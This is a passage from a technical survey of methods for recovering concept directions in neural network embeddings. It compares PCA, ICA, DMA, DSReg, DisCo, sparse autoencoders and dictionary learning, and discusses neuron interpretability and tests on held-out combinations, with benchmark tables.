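| Original coordinates | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.238 |
| PCA | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.376 | 0.238 |
| ICA | 0.652 | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.409 |
| IMA | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.302 | 0.295 |
| DMA | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.411 | 0.435 |

Without correlation, ICA scored by far the highest, at 0.652 compared with 0.369 for DMA. Training a classifier pushes embeddings into separate clusters, which makes their distribution far from normal and gives ICA a strong signal. With correlation, ICA's score fell by half and DMA scored highest. But the difference between DMA and PCA at s = 0.2 was smaller than the standard errors, and no method scored high enough under correlation to justify treating a direction as a single concept.

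The network uses six coordinates for four concepts, which complicates the comparison. For the row of original coordinates, Leemann and colleagues kept the first four, which may not have been the most informative.

The last test used 30 directions extracted from a ResNet50 classifier trained to recognise the 200 bird species in CUB. The first DMA direction ordered the photographs from black birds to white ones. For a broader comparison, each direction was matched to whichever of CUB's 312 attributes had the highest rank correlation with it across species. The positive and negative halves of a direction were treated separately, since the opposite of "white" may be a separate attribute.

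| Method | Best direction | Average of 30 directions |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.789 | 0.440 |
| ICA | 0.515 | 0.390 |
| ACE | 0.623 | 0.527 |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.655 | 0.545 |
| IMA | 0.657 | 0.535 |
| DMA | 0.701 | 0.559 |

ACE and ConceptSHAP are earlier methods for finding concepts without labels and have no recovery guarantees. DMA had the highest average, but it was only 0.014 above ConceptSHAP's. Leemann and colleagues report that PCA and ICA did little better than random directions.

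These numbers can't establish that DMA recovered the right directions, because nobody knows the true factors behind the photographs. With 312 attributes, most directions will correlate with at least one. A direction that matches "white" may also respond to water if many white birds are seabirds. The test therefore shows that people can name some of the directions, which is a much weaker result than recovery.

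### The number of directions

All four theorems assume that the embedding has exactly as many coordinates as there are factors. With fewer coordinates than factors, no method can separate all the factors. Extra coordinates may contain noise or copies of factors, and some recovered directions then match no factor.

The Shapes3D autoencoders had the right number of directions, six. The bird classifier had 512 coordinates, and the researchers chose 30 directions arbitrarily, so no theorem covers that experiment. For photographs, the correct number is unknown and may not exist, since people can describe a scene in more or less detail. Anyone using these methods should at least check whether the same directions appear when they change the number.

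### Pixel footprints with overlap

DSReg, a method introduced by Zheng and colleagues in 2026, relaxes the requirement that factors change separate sets of pixels. It requires only that no two factors have the same footprint, meaning the set of pixels a factor affects. Footprints may overlap, and one may contain another. For example, a lamp can affect every pixel in a room while wall colour affects only the walls.

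DSReg starts from encoders that have recovered the factors up to an unknown rotation. Zheng and colleagues obtain these by training a network to predict the embedding of one video frame from that of the previous frame, while keeping the embeddings normally distributed. Under their assumptions about the factors, this provably leaves only the rotation to find. They then freeze the encoder and proceed as follows:

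1. Whiten the embeddings and choose a number of images as anchors.
2. For each anchor, find the images with the most similar embeddings and use regression to estimate how each pixel changes with each coordinate.
3. Choose the rotation that minimises the sum of the absolute values of these estimates.

If a pixel depends only on wall colour, with a slope of 1, the slopes along the true axes are 1 and 0, which sum to 1. After a 45-degree rotation, both slopes are 0.71 and the sum is 1.41, so minimising the sum favours the true axes. DSReg doesn't need the laziness assumption because it measures how pixels vary with the embedding rather than how the encoder responds to pixels.

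Recovering directions by looking for sparse slopes requires the pixels' responses to the factors to vary between scenes. Suppose a pixel always has slopes of 1 and 1 for two factors. A 45-degree rotation changes them to 1.41 and 0, which looks sparser but is wrong. If the ratio of the slopes varies between scenes, no single rotation can produce this false zero in every scene. In simulations, making the responses about 10% nonlinear was enough to restore good recovery.

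On Shapes3D with independent, normally distributed factors, DSReg raised the mean correlation coefficient from 0.640 to 0.921 and the DCI score from 0.298 to 0.901, while R² stayed at 0.861. In a simulation with exactly normal factors, DSReg reached 0.90. PCA and ICA scored at most 0.64, close to the 0.65 obtained with no rotation, as expected when the data form a round cloud that looks the same from every direction.

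The DCI score of 0.901 isn't comparable with the scores of Leemann and colleagues, who used correlated factors and different encoders. Zheng and colleagues did not test DMA and left a version of their method based on orthogonal pixel effects to future work. When they trained encoders on data with correlated factors, DSReg still improved recovery. But DSReg can only rotate whitened embeddings, so it can't fully separate factors that remain correlated.

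They also tested embeddings with more coordinates than factors, using 16 or 32 coordinates for eight factors. They first kept the eight directions on which the pixels depended most. DSReg then came within 0.001 of the best rotation that could be found with labels. This approach handles the extra coordinates but still requires knowing the number of factors.

When two factors have identical footprints, DSReg finds the plane that contains them but not their directions within it. *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, the other paper by Zheng and colleagues, generalises this kind of partial recovery. Suppose that wall pixels depend on lighting and wall colour, while object pixels depend on lighting, object colour and object size. Under fairly weak assumptions, a model that fits the data with as few dependencies as possible will separate lighting, which affects both groups of pixels, from wall colour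 and from the pair of object factors. Object colour and size may stay mixed with each other. If the footprints are varied enough, the model will separate every factor, even if the factors are statistically dependent.

Other guarantees require conditions that photographs often violate. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) lists several such conditions from earlier work, including that objects never hide one another and that their contributions to the image add up. Pixel-based criteria don't transfer directly to text, because words can't be changed by small amounts the way a pixel's brightness can. For language models, *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) proposes a theory linking linear patterns in embeddings to the variables behind the text.

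### Searching an image generator for distinct effects

An image generator is a network that turns a vector of random numbers into a picture. Moving the vector in some directions changes the picture in ways people can recognise. Ren, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Disentangled Representation by Exploiting Pretrained Generative Models*, search for such directions with a method they call DisCo. The generator stays fixed throughout:

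1. Start with 64 candidate directions.
2. Generate a picture from a random vector, move the vector along one candidate direction, and generate a second picture.
3. Pass both pictures through a new encoder with 32 outputs. The absolute difference between the two results, scaled to length 1, describes the visible change.
4. Adjust the directions and the encoder together so that changes from the same direction have similar descriptions and changes from different directions do not.

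An additional penalty favours descriptions in which only one of the 32 outputs changes. On Shapes3D, adding it raised the mutual information gap from 0.134 to 0.547. With 64 candidate directions and six factors, several directions will have the same visible effect. DisCo therefore stops pushing two directions apart if the similarity between their effects exceeds 0.95. Lowering this threshold to 0.7 reduced the DCI score from 0.730 to 0.396, presumably because DisCo then merged directions with different effects.

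With the StyleGAN2 generator, DisCo had an average DCI score of 0.708 on Shapes3D over 25 runs. The best earlier method for searching a trained generator scored 0.525, and the best of three models trained from scratch to separate the factors scored 0.613. On MPI3D, DisCo scored only 0.292, slightly below the 0.318 of an earlier method. All these scores measure the new encoder, not the directions in the generator.

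Ren and colleagues tested the directions on faces, using a score that is higher when a direction changes one attribute and leaves others alone. DisCo had the best overall score, 0.591 against 0.549 for the next method. It also led on smiling, baldness and blonde hair, but on youth it scored 0.516 while another method reached 0.627.

DisCo has no recovery guarantee and could find directions that mix concepts. For example, one direction might make the wall and floor both bluer, while another makes the wall bluer and the floor greener. Each has a consistent visible effect, and the two effects are easy enough to tell apart that an encoder could give each its own output. The pair would satisfy DisCo's criterion just as well as separate directions for wall and floor color.

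Whether DisCo finds single factors therefore depends partly on how the generator already arranges them. StyleGAN2 first converts its random input into an intermediate vector, and earlier work had found directions in that space easier to interpret. Ren and colleagues' results on Shapes3D support this, with a mutual information gap of 0.547 when searching the intermediate space, compared with 0.242 for the raw input.

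## Do sparse autoencoders find the true directions?

PCA, ICA and DMA can't recover more directions than an embedding has dimensions, but people can name far more concepts than that. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this limit by assuming that each input contains only a few of many possible concepts. On artificial data that satisfy this assumption, some recent versions recover nearly all the true directions. In trained networks, nobody knows the true directions, and separate SAE training runs return partly different ones.

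Three concepts in a two-number embedding show how the assumption helps. Let their effect directions be

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The concept directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ sum to zero, so no linear readout can separate the concepts. But if each input contains at most two of them, in positive amounts, the embedding (0.5, 0.87) must be d₁ + d₂. Both −d₃ and 2d₁ + 2d₂ + d₃ give the same embedding, but the first uses a negative amount and the second uses all three concepts.

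### How an SAE works

An SAE has a dictionary, a matrix D whose columns are candidate effect directions, usually called atoms. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, used 4,096 atoms for embeddings with 768 entries and allowed 40 atoms per input. The calculation has four steps:

1. Encoder: subtract a learned offset b from the embedding e, and take the dot product of the result with each row of a matrix W. The rows of W act as readout directions, one per atom.
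2. Sparsity rule: keep the k largest dot products and set the rest to zero. This is the TopK rule. Other SAEs set only the negative values to zero and penalise the sum of the rest. The resulting list of amounts, z, is the code.
3. Reconstruction: multiply each atom by its amount and add everything up, which gives ê = Dz + b.
4. Training: adjust W, D and b to reduce the squared error ‖e − ê‖² over many millions of embeddings.

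Apart from the offset, the third step is the linear model e = Dz again, now with more columns than rows.

Dictionary learning is much older than SAEs and fits the same model without an encoder. It holds D fixed and finds the code z, with at most k non-zero entries, that minimises ‖e − Dz‖, then updates D and repeats. Finding the best code is intractable in general, so algorithms approximate it, for example by adding one column of D at a time. An SAE replaces this search with a single matrix multiplication, which is fast enough for billions of embeddings.

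The shortcut reduces accuracy. In the three-concept example, the embedding d₁ + 0.2d₂ has dot products of 0.9, −0.3 and −0.6 with the three directions, so an encoder with those directions as its rows would miss the second concept. A different W could work for this input, but no W works for every input, because the amount of the first concept is one linear function of the embedding when the second concept is present and a different one when the third is.

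Non-negative matrix factorisation is closely related to SAEs. It approximates a table of non-negative numbers, such as the outputs of a layer that sets negative values to zero, as the product of two non-negative tables, one listing the parts and the other their amounts in each input. Most SAEs also require non-negative amounts, but their atoms, which correspond to the parts, can have negative entries. The factorisation normally uses fewer parts than there are dimensions, and non-negativity alone doesn't make it unique. If all the data lie well inside the cone formed by the parts, a slightly wider or narrower cone fits just as well.

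### When the answer is unique

For a fixed dictionary, the classical guarantee of a unique code is the restricted isometry property. It requires that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every sufficiently sparse z, with δ well below 1. For two atoms of length 1, δ is the absolute cosine between them, so it would be 0.6 for the two effect directions in the room example. For larger sets, a small δ means that the atoms in the set are nearly orthogonal to each other.

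To see why this helps, suppose that two codes, z and z′, both reconstruct an embedding to within a distance ε. Then D(z − z′) has a length of at most 2ε, and the left-hand inequality gives

‖z − z′‖ ≤ 2ε / √(1 − δ).

If the reconstruction is perfect, the codes are identical. If ε is 0.1, they differ by at most 0.21 when δ is 0.1, but can differ by as much as 2 when δ is 0.99. The difference between the codes can involve every atom active in either code, so the inequality must hold for sets of up to 2k atoms.

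Nobody can check all such sets, because there are more than 10⁹⁶ ways to choose even 40 atoms from 4,096. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler condition in a related proof, requiring every absolute cosine between atoms to be below 1/(2k − 1). That limit is 0.33 for two active atoms (k = 2) but 0.013 for 40. Any 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.03, so no dictionary of this size can meet the condition for 40 active atoms.

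Nelson and colleagues therefore require restricted isometry only for sets of atoms that the data produce, meaning those active in at least one of two randomly chosen inputs. They prove that if two SAEs meet this requirement and three other conditions hold, the SAEs have nearly the same atoms and codes, up to order and sign.

To find the true directions, a sparse autoencoder must have low reconstruction error, and the concepts must occur in varied combinations. Suppose some inputs contain only wall colour and size. Their embeddings lie in a plane, and many pairs of directions in that plane would fit them. If other inputs contain only wall colour and shape, their embeddings lie in a second plane, and the two planes meet in a single line, which is the direction for wall colour. If two concepts always occur together, no such intersection can separate them. The amounts of each concept must also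 vary enough for the inputs to fill each plane. When Nelson and colleagues checked the proof by computer, they found that their original version of this last condition was too weak and replaced it.

### The same dictionary can give different codes

A stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. Nelson and colleagues prove this with a construction like the following. Let four of the atoms be

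(1, 0), (0, 1), (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89).

The embedding (1, 1) is the sum of the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1), and also 0.75 times the sum of the other two atoms. Both codes are exact and use two atoms, so two SAEs could learn identical dictionaries and still assign entirely different concepts to the same picture.

They tried to make SAEs more stable by changing the TopK design in three ways. They allowed negative amounts, so that one atom can represent both a concept and its opposite. They added a penalty for violating restricted isometry, and they replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines the code over five steps. The table shows how well separate training runs agreed with each added change. The first number in each cell is the average absolute cosine between matched atoms. The second is the overlap of the active atoms, the number active in both runs divided by the number active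 in either.

| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M (text) | DINOv2 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606, 0.113 | 0.813, 0.398 | 0.836, 0.519 |
| Negative amounts allowed | 0.935, 0.487 | 0.873, 0.631 | 0.862, 0.524 |
| Isometry penalty added | 0.933, 0.487 | 0.858, 0.526 | 0.846, 0.585 |
| Five-step encoder added | 0.999, 0.997 | 0.797, 0.375 | 0.807, 0.356 |

With 40 active atoms in each run, an overlap of 0.398 means that about 23 are the same, and 0.631 means about 31.

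On artificial data, the complete design was almost perfectly stable, and the reconstruction error fell from 0.447 to 0.001. But about half of the true amounts in these data were negative, and an ordinary TopK SAE can't represent a negative amount with a single atom, so the comparison partly favours the new design by construction.

The results for real networks are much less clear. The five-step encoder reconstructed the embeddings best, with an error of 0.148 on Pythia compared with 0.166 for TopK, but its codes were the least stable. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. The isometry penalty made the codes more stable on DINOv2 but less stable on Pythia. None of the changes had much effect on how well a few atoms could predict known concepts in Pythia, where accuracy stayed between 0.906 and 0.909.

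### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

If two runs return different directions, at least one of the runs is wrong. But two runs can also return the same wrong directions, as PCA always does in the room example. Nelson and colleagues' theorem only concerns agreement between runs, and they say it doesn't guarantee recovery of the process that generated the data.

Good reconstruction isn't evidence that an SAE has found the true directions either. In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) generated artificial pairs of image and text embeddings from known atoms. When shared concepts had the same direction in images and text, a standard SAE explained at least 99% of the variance, but its atoms matched the true ones in usage with an accuracy of only 0.29. A version trained to give an image and its caption similar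 codes raised this to 0.52 without reconstructing the data any worse. When the directions differed between images and text, both versions scored about 0.82. The added training therefore improved recovery only when the directions were shared, and even then the SAE missed much of the structure.

### Searching for the code instead of predicting it

If the one-step encoder gives inaccurate codes, training will adjust the atoms to fit those errors. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, therefore return to dictionary learning and drop the encoder altogether. Their method, ConSDL, repeats three steps:

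1. For each embedding, search for the non-negative code that minimises ½‖e − Dz − b‖² plus λ times the sum of the amounts.
2. Keep the atoms with non-zero amounts and refit those amounts without the penalty. If a single atom has a true amount of 3 and λ is 0.5, the first step gives 2.5 and the refit restores 3.
3. Hold the codes fixed and update the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error. An extra penalty discourages atoms that are active on the same input from becoming too similar.

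One experiment compared ConSDL with six kinds of SAE on artificial 768-entry embeddings. Each embedding combined about 60 true directions from a set of between 3,072 and 12,288. When all directions were equally common, a TopK SAE's atoms had an average cosine of 0.98 with the true directions for a set of 3,072. This fell to 0.81 with twice as many directions, 0.23 with three times as many and 0.18 with four times as many, which is little better than random. ConSDL recovered nearly all the true directions in all 16 settings, including those where some concepts were far more common than others.

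Choi and colleagues also kept the trained TopK dictionaries but replaced their codes with ones found by search. With 3,072 true directions, the correlation between recovered and true amounts rose from 0.862 to 0.947. With 12,288, it stayed at 0.023. Finding better codes after training can't make up for a bad dictionary, so the search has to be part of training.

On four small image and language networks, matched atoms from separate ConSDL runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, and the codes had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are about 2% and 13% higher than the best earlier result on each measure. ConSDL's atoms predicted labelled concepts about as well as other methods' atoms did. The search makes training slower, and Choi and colleagues haven't tested ConSDL on models with billions of parameters.

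In the artificial data, agreement between runs correlated strongly with recovery of the true directions (0.90) and codes (0.99) across methods and settings. But Choi and colleagues built all these data as sparse sums of fixed directions, so the result may not hold for networks whose embeddings have a different structure. Redundant atoms can also inflate agreement. On Pythia, removing the penalty on similar atoms raised agreement between dictionaries from 0.81 to 0.84 but produced 3,191 duplicates among 12,288 atoms.

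### Splitting, absorption and mixing

Even in a reproducible dictionary, the atoms depend on the dictionary's size. In a small ConSDL dictionary for the image encoder CLIP, one atom responded to golden retrievers. A dictionary four times as large, with more atoms allowed per image, had six similar atoms for features such as fur, tails and muzzles, an effect researchers call splitting.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, explain splitting with the example of pets. Suppose "pet", "dog" and "cat" have orthogonal effect directions p, d and c of length 1, and every pet is a dog or a cat. A picture of a dog then has the embedding p + d, and a picture of a cat has p + c. The best dictionary depends on how many atoms are available:

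- With one atom, the best direction is proportional to p + 0.5d + 0.5c if dogs and cats are equally common. It responds to every pet but mixes three concepts.
- With two atoms, p + d and p + c reconstruct every picture exactly. No atom responds to all pets any more.
- With three atoms, the dictionary can contain p, d and c themselves, but each picture then needs two active atoms instead of one.

A sparsity rule can favour the split version even when there is room for all three atoms. The vector p + d has length 1.41, so a single atom of length 1 in that direction can represent it with an amount of 1.41. Separate atoms for "pet" and "dog" need amounts that sum to 2, so a penalty on the sum is larger for them.

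Absorption is a partial version of splitting, in which the general atom survives but stops responding to some of its examples. If z₁ is the amount of "pet" and z₂ the amount of "dog", then

z₁p + z₂d = (z₁ − z₂)p + z₂(p + d).

When both amounts are 1, the right-hand side doesn't use the "pet" atom. That atom still responds to cats, but anyone who used it to find pets would miss every dog. SpLiCE's coefficient of zero for "animal" in a picture of a tiger looks similar.

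Peng and colleagues found this pattern in SAEs trained on text embeddings from one of Google's Gemini models. In a dictionary of 512 atoms, one atom responded to 96% of the inputs starting with "ab" and 88% of those starting with "ap", as well as to other prefixes starting with "a". With 2,048 atoms, the best atom for "a" responded to only 24% of the "ab" inputs and 34% of the "ap" inputs, because other atoms combined the direction for "a" with those for the longer prefixes. With 131,072 atoms, an atom for "a" again responded to most of both (95% and 93%), and the longer prefixes had their own atoms.

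Small dictionaries also mix concepts that are only loosely related. One atom in a dictionary of 4,096 atoms responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had separate atoms for these.

Peng and colleagues argue that the failures come from dictionaries that are too small or too sparse. They assume that embeddings really are sparse sums of fixed "atomic" directions. They then prove that a dictionary with m atoms recovers, to a chosen accuracy, every atomic direction whose frequency pᵢ satisfies

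pᵢ ≥ C · T(m).

Here T(m) is the total frequency of all atomic directions except the m most common, and C is a constant. Larger dictionaries have a smaller T(m), so they recover more rare directions while keeping the common ones. The proof requires the right number of active atoms and, for any two concepts, some inputs that contain the first without the second.

A second theorem covers hierarchies like the pet example. It guarantees atoms that respond to the right inputs, but those atoms may not point in the exact concept directions. It rules out absorption by assuming that the amount of "dog" can exceed the amount of "pet". When it does, z₁ − z₂ is negative, which an SAE with non-negative amounts can't represent. It is unclear whether real concepts behave this way.

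Tests of the theory used two large text-embedding models, with dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 atoms. About 70% of the atoms in a 4,096-atom dictionary had a match in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their atoms, while PCA directions matched in at most 15% of cases. In three hierarchies with known labels, covering prefixes, places and species, detection was on average best with the two largest dictionaries. When the smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active atoms as the largest, the dip in detection for the prefix "a" disappeared, so an overly strict sparsity rule may be the main cause of splitting.

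These results count against the view that SAE atoms are mostly arbitrary, but the test for a match was loose, since two atoms matched if their cosine was at least 0.7. The split atom p + d has a cosine of 0.71 with p, so it would count as a match for "pet" although it represents "dog" just as strongly. Peng and colleagues also use the largest dictionary as a stand-in for the true directions when they describe what the smaller dictionaries mix.

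### Curved concepts cut into pieces

A single atom can't represent a concept whose values lie on a curve. Bhalla and colleagues examined embeddings from a middle layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B and found curved arrangements for days of the week, years, colours, ages and temperatures. They call these concept manifolds.

Suppose an embedding places the seven days on a circle in a plane. A small group of atoms could span the plane and represent each day as a different combination of those atoms, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture. If the amount of each atom must be non-negative, this takes at least three atoms, such as d₁, d₂ and d₃ from the start of this section. A dictionary could instead have seven atoms, one per day, which they call shattering. This reconstructs the days equally well and uses only one atom at a time, so a sparsity rule may favour it, but the atom for Tuesday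 doesn't show that Wednesday comes next. In dilution, which lies between the two, many redundant atoms cover overlapping stretches of the circle.

To see how these outcomes arise, they trained SAEs on artificial mixtures of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the shapes best when they used about four atoms per input. They shattered the shapes when they used fewer atoms and diluted them when they used more.

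In Llama, all five kinds of SAE tested diluted the curves, using many more atoms to reconstruct a curve than the number of dimensions it occupied. For calendar years, most SAEs had some atoms that responded to the final digit, and so became active once every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. Someone who looked at only one of these atoms could easily miss that it was part of a representation of time.

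Bhalla and colleagues tried to recover concepts that were split across several atoms by grouping those atoms. Cosines between atoms were a poor guide, because atoms for different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions. Patterns of joint activity worked better, including a tendency for some atoms never to be active together. They fitted a statistical model that separates direct links between pairs of atoms from the effects of how often each atom is active. Without using labels, they found groups of atoms for colours, temperatures and uncertainty in scientific measurements. Their comparison of grouping measures used only three concepts with three atoms each, and they describe the approach as a workaround.

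They also suggest that curvature explains why dictionaries are unstable, since one curve can be cut into pieces in many equally good ways. Peng and colleagues disagree that curves require a new basic unit. They show that atomic directions whose amounts are correlated can produce curved arrangements by themselves, and that small groups of SAE atoms reproduce the curves for dates and colours. Both accounts allow a group of atoms to represent a curve, but they differ on whether the individual atoms mean anything.

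A more basic objection is that a direction may not keep its meaning when its amount changes. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different lengths. An SAE would treat these as four amounts of one concept. Hewitt optimised the vector for this effect, so the experiment doesn't show how often the embeddings of ordinary text behave this way.

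### Are single neurons already clean?

Researchers turned to SAEs partly because individual neurons seemed impossible to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic said many neurons respond to unrelated inputs, citing one in an image classifier that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. In late 2026, several researchers argued that this view was mistaken.

The best-known argument comes from Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, examined neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, splitting each into two half-neurons, one for positive activations and one for negative. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of these half-neurons had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Many apparent mixtures turned out to be extensions of one idea. For example, one neuron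 first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself" as training progressed. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one considers a single function.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to a language model's output instead of what activates them. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a version of Llama-3.1-8B promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The 1% finding is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because it allows a neuron to contribute one concept on one occasion and an unrelated one on another.

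Other studies measured how few neurons a model needs at a time. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that keeping only the most active 320 of 4,096 selected neurons in each layer of one model raised its prediction loss by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons 23 models need to stay within the same limit on loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Explaining one prediction by a large model may therefore involve a very long list of neurons, even if each is easy to describe.

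Most of these results concern neurons, the hidden units inside a layer, so they don't show that the entries of an embedding are clean. Each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed vector and adds the result to the residual stream, the running embedding that passes from layer to layer (Shone and Dunlap, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, 2026). In Llama-3.1-8B, each layer has 14,336 neurons but the embedding has only 4,096 entries, so every entry receives contributions from many neurons. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models compress many concepts into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the need for compression is much greater in the stream. If so, neurons can be clean even when the embedding represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

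The neurons' fixed vectors provide a dictionary for the embedding without any training. Anyone with access to the whole network can also read the neurons' activations to see how much each vector contributes. If only the embedding is available, they would still have to work out which neurons contributed to it, and knowing the dictionary doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

Image classifiers are different, because researchers often use the activations of a late layer's neurons as the embedding. Cammarata reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early classifier, were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after changes to the architecture that kept the model's size and training data the same. In such a network, the embedding's own coordinates could be good concept directions. But these figures depend on judgements about what each neuron appears to detect, which can be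 wrong, as with the "flame" neuron that responded to darkness.

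## Do the directions hold for combinations and settings left out of the fit?

Someone who labels a neuron by looking at the pictures that activate it most can miss a second property those pictures share, as happened with flames and darkness. Pictures with only one of the two properties can reveal the mistake. A direction for flames should still respond to a campfire at noon but not to an unlit street at night.

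What we can learn from such a test depends on how the test images differ from those used to fit the direction. The table lists four kinds of difference, roughly from easiest to hardest.

| New in the test | Example | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Images | another picture of a red cube | the fit follows accidents of the training images |
| Combinations of known values | a red sphere, after red cubes and blue spheres | the direction relies on a concept that accompanied its own |
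| Object classes | a furry animal of a species missing from the fit | the direction describes particular objects, not their shared property |
| Visual settings | three raised fingers, after handwritten threes | the encoder uses different directions in different settings |

Success on an easy test is weak evidence of success on harder ones. For example, ConceptBasis worked on new object classes, but the LEACE subspace for speaker identity left out much of what distinguishes new speakers.

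### New pairs are harder than new triples

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) grades new combinations by how many factor values a test image shares with the most similar training image. Suppose the factors are size, shape and object hue, and the test images show small blue cubes. If only small blue cubes are missing from the training data, the test images share two values with small red cubes. If all small cubes, all blue cubes and all small blue objects are missing, the test images share at most one value with any training image.

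A network can pass the easier test without separating the factors. If it has a single feature for "small cube", it can learn that feature from small cubes of other colours, and the feature will then respond to a small blue cube. The harder test removes all small cubes from training.

Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 image classifiers on six datasets, including Shapes3D, keeping the amount of training data fixed. Accuracy usually rose with the number of shared values, and Shapes3D and dSprites showed a clear gap in accuracy between one shared value and two. No classifier could handle factor values that were missing from training entirely, partly because a classifier trained without purple objects is never trained to output "purple". *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) similarly grades tests on Shapes3D by whether a combination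 differs from the training data in one factor or two.

In both studies, the whole network was trained without the held-out combinations. When combinations are left out only while fitting directions to an already trained encoder, success shows that the directions work for new combinations, but not that the encoder would have represented those combinations equally well without training on them.

### A protocol for Shapes3D

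Shapes3D has ten object hues and four shapes, which make 40 pairs with 12,000 images each. A test on new pairs could go as follows:

1. Leave out eight pairs, or 96,000 images. Choose them so that each shape loses two hues and no hue loses more than one shape. Every hue and every shape then still appears in the fit.
2. Set aside a tenth of the other 384,000 images as new images of familiar pairs.
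3. Fit the directions for hue and shape on the remaining 345,600 images.
4. Measure accuracy on the new images and on the new pairs. The drop from one to the other shows how much the directions depend on familiar pairs.
5. Repeat with different pairs. Five rounds are enough to leave out each of the 40 pairs once.

Leaving out pairs itself creates a correlation between hue and shape. If red spheres are left out, none of the spheres in the fit are red, but three of the 24 pairs with other shapes are. The difference of group means for "sphere" therefore includes −0.125 times the direction for red, which lowers the scores of the red spheres used in the test. Joint regression on hue and shape removes this bias if their effects are additive.

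Random guessing gives the right shape 25% of the time. A readout that relies on hue can do worse, because the red objects in the fit have every shape except the one being tested. Accuracy well below 25% on new pairs therefore suggests that the readout uses a shortcut.

A stricter test is to predict the embedding itself. In each of the 12,000 rooms, the red sphere's embedding should equal the red cube's plus the blue sphere's minus the blue cube's. If these three are (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), the prediction is (2, 1). An actual embedding of (1.5, 1.5) might still fall on the correct side of every boundary, but it would show that the effects of hue and shape don't add.

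The whole protocol should also be repeated with two controls, an encoder of the same design with random weights and the original encoder with shuffled labels. Shuffling the shape labels across all images should lower accuracy to about 25% everywhere, and a higher score suggests that the test labels influenced the fit.

A more informative control shuffles labels by pair, giving all images of a hue–shape pair the same random shape label. If the embedding has a separate dimension for every pair, a probe can learn these labels and score close to 100% on new images of familiar pairs, but it can only guess on new pairs. An additive embedding has only 12 dimensions for hue and shape, nine for the differences between hues and three for those between shapes, so a probe usually can't fit the random labels. If a probe scores high on this control, success with the real labels on new images of familiar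 pairs is weak evidence of a concept direction.

### Why random encoders do well

A linear probe can often read factors from an untrained network, which makes such a network a harder baseline to beat than it may seem. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a network with random weights computes many different nonlinear functions of its input. With enough of these functions, some weighted sum of them will approximate almost any smooth property of the image.

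They demonstrated this by converting two known factors into 256 random waves and passing them through a small network. When the network had about 100 hidden units, a linear probe recovered both factors almost perfectly, even though the network's weights were random. The random network also did nearly as well as trained ones on data outside the training range, but only when it was much wider. So even a held-out test needs a comparison with a random network.

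To tell the networks apart, Kutluozen and colleagues also reverse the regression and measure the share of the embedding's variance that the factors can predict. With 1,024 hidden units, this reverse R² was about 0.2 for the random network, 0.78 after ordinary training, and 0.99 after training with a penalty on large weights. The ordinary R² was about 1 for all three.

Six trained image encoders had more of this structure than random networks, but much less than an embedding made up mostly of the known factors. On Shapes3D, dSprites and MPI3D, probe accuracy did not track the share of variance due to the factors. A direction can be right even when the reverse R² is low. An encoder for photographs may represent thousands of properties, so the six Shapes3D factors could each have a clean direction and still explain little of the variance. A factor that follows a curve, such as hue, also lowers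 the reverse R².

### A theorem about new combinations

Uselis and colleagues ask what an embedding must look like if readouts fitted on some combinations are to work on all of them. They set three requirements:

- Divisibility: for every combination of concept values, some region of the embedding space gets exactly those values from the readouts.
- Transferability: readouts fitted on any allowed training set classify every combination correctly.
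- Stability: readouts fitted on any two allowed training sets give the same probabilities for every input.

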